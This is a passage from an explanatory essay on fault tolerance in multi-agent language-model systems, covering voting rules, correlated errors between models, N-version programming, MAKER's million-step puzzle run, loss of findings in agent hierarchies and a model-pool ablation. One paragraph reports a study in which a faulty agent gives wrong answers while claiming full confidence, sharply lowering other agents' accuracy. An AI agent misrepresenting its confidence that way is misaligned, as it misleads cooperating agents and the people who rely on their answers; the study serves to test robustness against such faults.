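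The vote's only failure came from its fallback rule, which turned a crash, usually the easiest fault to handle, into a wrong answer. A server error had removed Gemini's answer, so the rule required the two remaining agents to agree. Qwen had left out a hazard, so the system left it out too. With a working third agent, the vote would probably have been right.

The combining rule is a single point of failure, so its error rate sets a minimum for the whole system's error rate, just as a shared cause of failure does for three copies of a component. Tunctürk and colleagues estimated that the tripled system would fail on 3.6–6.2% of requests with a voter that almost never failed, depending on their starting assumptions. With a voter that failed 5% of the time, the estimate rose to 8.3–10.8%, about the same as for Gemini alone (8.2–12.6%).

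Tripling the last agent also does not correct errors made by the first two. If the first agent opens the page for the wrong chemical, all three readers will correctly report that chemical's hazards and agree. The experiment could not measure how often this happens, because it used saved copies of the right pages. To protect against it, a designer would have to triple the whole pipeline or check the page before the readers see it.

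Nine substances is also a very small sample. All of Gemini's failures came from one substance and all of Qwen's from three others. If the two models had failed independently from run to run, they should have failed together about three times, but they never did. This is only weak evidence of useful diversity, because one substance and a set of three, each picked at random from the seven harder ones, would have a 4 in 7 chance of not overlapping.

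Other ways of combining answers can do much worse than a simple vote. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of seven agents on mathematics problems. Four used a strong model, two used a weak one, and the seventh gave wrong answers and claimed complete confidence in them. When the agents trusted one another's stated confidence, the strong agents' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 41% and 50%. When each agent scored the messages it received and ignored the worst ones, the strong agents finished between 77% and 80%, which was no better than they had done alone.

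### Do separate versions fail separately?

Software engineers argued about independent failures long before language models existed. In N-version programming, which Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) traces to 1978, separate teams write several versions of a program from the same specification. The versions run side by side and a voter compares their outputs. The method relies on the hope that different programmers will make different mistakes.

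In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether 27 independently written versions of one program would fail independently. Each version went through a million automated tests, and many versions failed in the same way on the same inputs. Ganssle, editor of *The Embedded Muse*, quotes their conclusion that the results ruled out independence at the 99% confidence level for this particular program.

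Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had described it inaccurately. Versions that share some failures can still mask others, so a vote may well be worth having despite the experiment's finding. But nobody can calculate the voted system's reliability just by multiplying the versions' failure rates.

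Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no feasible experiment could justify assuming that failures are independent at the very high levels of reliability the most critical systems need. For example, to show with 95% confidence that a failure occurs less than once in a billion runs, a tester would need about three billion runs without a failure.

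Interest in the method has returned because language models can write extra versions of a program cheaply, as Shape of Code notes. But language models may be less independent than human programmers, since they learn from much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The rate was substantially higher for models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. It was also higher for more accurate models, which are the ones a designer would most like to combine.

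Part of this agreement comes from bad test questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions, each with ten options, that all 37 models in the study got wrong. If the models had been guessing, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular wrong answer. All 37 chose the same wrong answer on one question, and 36 did so on six others. Some of the questions turned out to be flawed, so the models may have agreed on those because their answer was right.

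Flawed questions are unlikely to explain all the errors that models share. In a test of 15 models reported in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If the errors had been independent and each model had been right only 80% of the time, the vote would have been right on more than 99%.

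For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models gave the right answer, but a vote could not identify that answer when most of the other models made the same mistake. Looking up the relevant law would probably help more than adding a sixteenth model.

### A million steps without an error

Voting can work very well when errors are close to independent. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MAKER that solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, with a third peg to spare, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. A model that gets 1% of moves wrong would typically make its first mistake after about 100.

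MAKER splits the job as finely as possible, with a new agent for every move:

1. The agent receives the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It returns the next move and the position that results.
2. The software discards the answer if it is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format.
3. More agents answer the same question until one answer is three votes ahead of every other.
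4. The winning position goes to the agents responsible for the next move.

Suppose each vote is right with probability p, and in the worst case all the wrong votes agree. If the rule requires a lead of k votes, the right answer wins with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

The whole puzzle is solved only if the right answer wins at all 1,048,575 steps, so the probability of success is this number raised to the power of 1,048,575. With p = 0.999, roughly the accuracy of the model MAKER used, that probability depends enormously on the required lead.

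| Required lead | Chance of a wrong move | Chance of completing the puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 1 in 1,000 | Practically zero |
| 2 votes | About 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 votes | About 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, like the number of gates in von Neumann's circuits. Most moves needed three votes, so the system cost about three times as much as letting one agent make each move.

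Frequent voting is essential. If each agent made 10,000 moves before a vote, almost every answer would contain a mistake, and two wrong answers would rarely match. The same reliability would then cost more than 10,000 times as much, according to Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula.

The votes all came from copies of one small model, GPT-4.1-mini, which seems to contradict the evidence on shared mistakes. The kind of mistake probably explains the difference. A wrong answer about Colombian law often reflects a misconception, which a model will repeat however many times someone asks, whereas a wrong move in this puzzle is mostly a random slip that another attempt usually corrects. When Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on the same 10,000 moves, it never got the same move wrong both times.

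Even here, the errors were not fully independent. On the full puzzle, the first two votes were both wrong more often than expected by chance, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. Discarding long or badly formatted answers helped reduce these shared errors. Excessive length and bad formatting both suggested that the model had become confused, and answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time. Repairing badly formatted answers instead, as many developers would, kept more of the shared errors.

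The task suited the method in several other ways. The prompt contained a strategy, so the agents did not have to work one out. The position of the disks was all each agent needed to know about the past. Each step had a single right answer, so the software could compare votes exactly, and the researchers could measure the model's accuracy on a sample of steps before paying for the full run. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short conventional program can also solve the puzzle. They used the puzzle to test whether agents can carry out a very long plan, and they leave open how many important problems can be broken down into such small steps.

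Like majority voting, the method lowers accuracy at a step where the most likely answer is wrong. With p = 0.4, requiring a lead of three votes gives the right answer only 23% of the time. One such step can make the final result wrong in a task where every step must be right.

### What gets lost between agents

Most teams pass along summaries rather than anything as exact as the position of 20 disks. He asks how many of the findings from agents at the bottom of a hierarchy reach the agent at the top, which writes the answer.

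In the model, an agent that receives b findings keeps each one with probability

C × b^(−δ),

where C is the chance of keeping a finding that arrives alone, and δ measures how quickly findings crowd one another out. If one agent handles all N findings itself, it keeps C × N^(1−δ) of them on average. If the work passes through k equal tiers, each agent handles only N^(1/k) findings, and the number that reach the top is

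Cᵏ × N^(1−δ).

The second factor is unchanged because smaller workloads reduce crowding at each tier, but the losses multiply from tier to tier and exactly cancel that benefit. Each additional tier also multiplies the result by another C, which is at most 1, so splitting the work never increases the number of findings that survive.

He estimated δ at 0.34 from 600 records of research agents at work, and C at 0.57 from how often an agent used a search result that arrived on its own. Other records suggested that about one in 16 instructions from one agent to another goes astray. These figures imply that each extra tier keeps about 54% of the findings. Of 100 findings, a single agent would use about 12 and a two-tier team about 6.

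The 54% figure is probably too pessimistic, because search results that the agent ignored as irrelevant count as losses. The estimate of C also comes from search results that an agent read itself, whereas a report from another agent has already been filtered once. The argument that splitting cannot help is more reliable than the figure, provided retention follows the formula. If agents could summarise small batches with almost no loss, several tiers might be better.

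A hierarchy improves integrity, according to He, because fewer errors enter the top agent's working text. That text lasts for the whole task, so any error in it persists, while a subordinate's errors disappear when it finishes. If each item that reaches the top is wrong with probability 2%, an agent that takes in 100 findings directly has a 13% chance of avoiding every error, compared with 82% for one that reads ten summaries. Balancing this benefit against the lost findings gives a best depth of two or three tiers for typical tasks.

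This calculation assumes that a summary is no more likely to be wrong than a single finding. If instead a summary of ten findings is wrong whenever any of the ten is, each summary is correct with probability 0.98¹⁰, or 82%, and all ten summaries are correct only 13% of the time, the same as without the hierarchy. The benefit depends on subordinates filtering out errors, and the experiments with damaged messages showed how often a verifier can accept incomplete evidence. He also concedes that the model is too harsh in treating any error at the top as a complete failure.

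Hierarchies may also save money, because a single agent that keeps everything in one long text has to reread it as the work goes on. According to He's estimate, a two-tier team delivers more findings than a single agent at equal cost once the number of findings exceeds about 400. In records of 7,244 real sessions with coding agents, only 7.8% involved any delegation. Agents mostly delegated early in a session and became slightly less likely to do so as their working text filled up, so they don't seem to have been responding to the growing text that makes delegation worthwhile.

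MAKER succeeded with a million handovers, even though He predicts a heavy loss at each one, because its agents pass on the complete position and several agents do every step. A correct handover therefore loses nothing. In He's hierarchy, each subordinate works on a different part of the task and no other agent has its findings, so the extra agents don't back one another up.

### Losing one model from a pool

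Specialist models can back one another up if their abilities overlap. *Mixture of Thoughts* (Fein-Ashley, Parikh and colleagues, 2025) combined seven open models with seven to eight billion parameters each, including one trained for mathematics and one for Chinese. For each question, a router picks three of them. One writes the answer, and small trained connections let it draw on the internal states of the other two. The models stay unchanged.

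The researchers then removed each model in turn without retraining anything. The table shows average accuracy over five tests and accuracy on GSM8K, the mathematics test.

| Pool | Average | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| All seven models | 60.5 | 72.2 |
| Without Mistral-7B (smallest loss) | 60.0 | 71.7 |
| Without the mathematics specialist | 59.6 | 71.4 |
| Without Dolphin-2.9 (largest loss) | 59.1 | 70.9 |
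| Dolphin-2.9 alone (best single model) | 54.6 | 69.8 |

The average loss was about one percentage point. The paper's text gives 0.57, but that is the smallest of the seven losses. Even without its most useful member, the pool did better than any single model. A simple vote among the same seven models scored 54.4, just below the best single model, and took more than six times as long.

Losing the mathematics specialist did so little harm on GSM8K because Dolphin-2.9, a general model, scored 69.8 on its own, compared with the specialist's 69.6. The Chinese specialist was not essential either, since another general model beat it on the Chinese test. This overlap is another example of degeneracy, like the boat with both sails and oars. A pool whose specialists had no such substitutes would presumably lose more when one was removed.

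Fein-Ashley and colleagues removed only one model at a time, and always completely. They did not test a model that stays in the pool and sends corrupted internal states to the others, or one that crashes halfway through an answer. Five of the seven models also belong to the Mistral family, so a flaw in that family could affect most of the pool at once. Every question still passes through the same router, which has no backup.
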